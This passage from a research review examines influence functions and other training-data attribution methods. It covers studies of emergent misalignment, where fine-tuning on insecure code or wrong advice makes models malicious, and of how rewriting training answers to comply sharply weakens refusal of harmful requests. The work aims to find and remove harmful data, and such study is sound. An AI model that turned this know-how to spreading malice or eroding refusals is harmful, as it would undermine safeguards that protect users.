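Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, then retrained them without the top-ranked examples. Removing the examples ranked highest by ordinary influence functions, computed with EK-FAC, reduced the bad behaviour in every setting. Using Concept Influence to rank the examples reduced it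 further according to the results section, although the abstract claims only comparable performance.

These results weaken Li and colleagues' general conclusion because they come from LoRA-tuned models of a similar size with a better estimator. They do not fully refute it, because half of the data was bad, a mixture on which Li and colleagues' estimators had also worked well.

Kowal and colleagues also tested a harder case, a public collection of assistant conversations of which only about 2% to 3% were toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and a malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Ranking examples by how strongly they activated the malice direction, which uses no gradients, gave the best result. A model trained on the 5% ranked safest had the same instruction score and a malice score of 0.8. In a speed test, this ranking took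 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 20 minutes for influence functions. But the ranking sometimes failed completely when the bad data didn't resemble the behaviour it caused, as when mistakes in maths problems made a model malicious. Gradient methods were more reliable in those cases.

Concept Influence requires the user to name the trait beforehand. This suits searching for the data behind a known fault, but is less useful for finding out why a model gave an unexpected answer.

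### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

If influential examples cause a behaviour, deleting them should weaken it and giving them more weight should strengthen it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested both predictions on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Using EK-FAC, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the strongest predicted effect in each direction, then deleted them or doubled their weight and retrained with the data in the same order.

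Neither change worked reliably. The effects were weak, varied during training and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and using other weights produced no consistent pattern. But when Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions and rewrote the answers, the behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and generally more than when they rewrote random examples.

They found the same contrast for refusing harmful requests. The table shows the largest model's scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests. Higher scores mean safer, and the score without any changes was 0.841.

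| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of examples that supposedly strengthen refusal made the model slightly less safe, and doubling the weight of those that supposedly weaken it made the model slightly safer. The differences are small enough to be noise, but a useful estimate should have produced larger ones. Rewriting examples had a far larger effect, though choosing influential ones to rewrite didn't always help. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score to 0.346, compared with 0.334 for influential ones.

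Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find good places to intervene even when reweighting has little effect. This is reasonable advice for changing a model, but it is weak as an explanation of the original model, because a rewritten answer teaches the model something that the original example did not. The success of rewriting shows that the selected questions are related to the behaviour. Deleting the original examples comes closer to testing whether they caused the behaviour, and deletion failed to change it.

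The result probably differs from Dai and colleagues' successful removals because the models learned the behaviour from different sources. Dai and colleagues' models started from random parameters and had no other source of grammar. Luo and colleagues' models were already pretrained, and may have learned to decline questions during pretraining or from the remaining 97.5% of the fine-tuning data.

### How far attribution methods agree

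If several methods that work in different ways picked out the same examples, their agreement would be some evidence that the examples matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, covering seven base models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. For each model, Schoenegger and Roth compared the methods' scores on 1,000 random documents.

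Across models, methods that used different kinds of information showed little agreement, and the rank correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based scores was negligible. Judging by the nearest neighbours of some documents, this may be because BM25 often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradients and embeddings tended to group documents by the kind of task or response.

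Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between plain gradient similarity and influence functions with a Hessian, accuracy was high even though the average rank correlation was negligible. They take this to mean that methods can agree on relative importance without agreeing on the full ranking.

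The high accuracy and the near-zero average correlation could also both occur if the two rankings are similar for some queries and nearly reversed for others. The prediction was fitted separately for each query and could use the scores in either direction, so a perfectly reversed ranking would count as perfectly predictable. If so, someone using one method in place of the other would sometimes mistake the most harmful examples for the most helpful.

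### The accuracy that each use needs

Finding data to remove is the least demanding use of a ranking. The ranking only has to be right about groups of examples on average, mistakes only remove some good data, and the user can retrain the model to check the result. Influence rankings met this standard in Kowal and colleagues' experiments, but activation-based rankings often meet it too and take far less computation. Influence functions are most worth the extra computation when harmful data doesn't resemble the harm it causes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train on next, and argues that the distinctive use of attribution is explanation.

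A person explaining an output reads a handful of examples and infers a cause from them, so those examples have to be both influential and typical of the many that are not shown. The scores also have to measure how much each example favoured the answer over its alternatives. For reflexives and for words that need a negative, Sindlinger and colleagues recovered the relevant sentences only when they compared the acceptable sentence with the unacceptable one. Someone explaining a chatbot's answer has to choose the alternative, and a different choice can change which text ranks highest. No experiment covered here removed just the top ten examples for a language model's answer and checked whether the answer changed.

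Crediting authors is the most demanding use, because payment depends on the size of each document's score, not only its rank. Normalising improves many rankings but discards the sizes. In the earlier example with gradients (6, 8) and (1, 0), the first text's author would receive 86% of the money under the plain dot product and 38% after normalising. Hundreds of authors who state the same fact could each receive almost nothing, because removing any one of their texts changes little. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and unwarranted blame, and Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.
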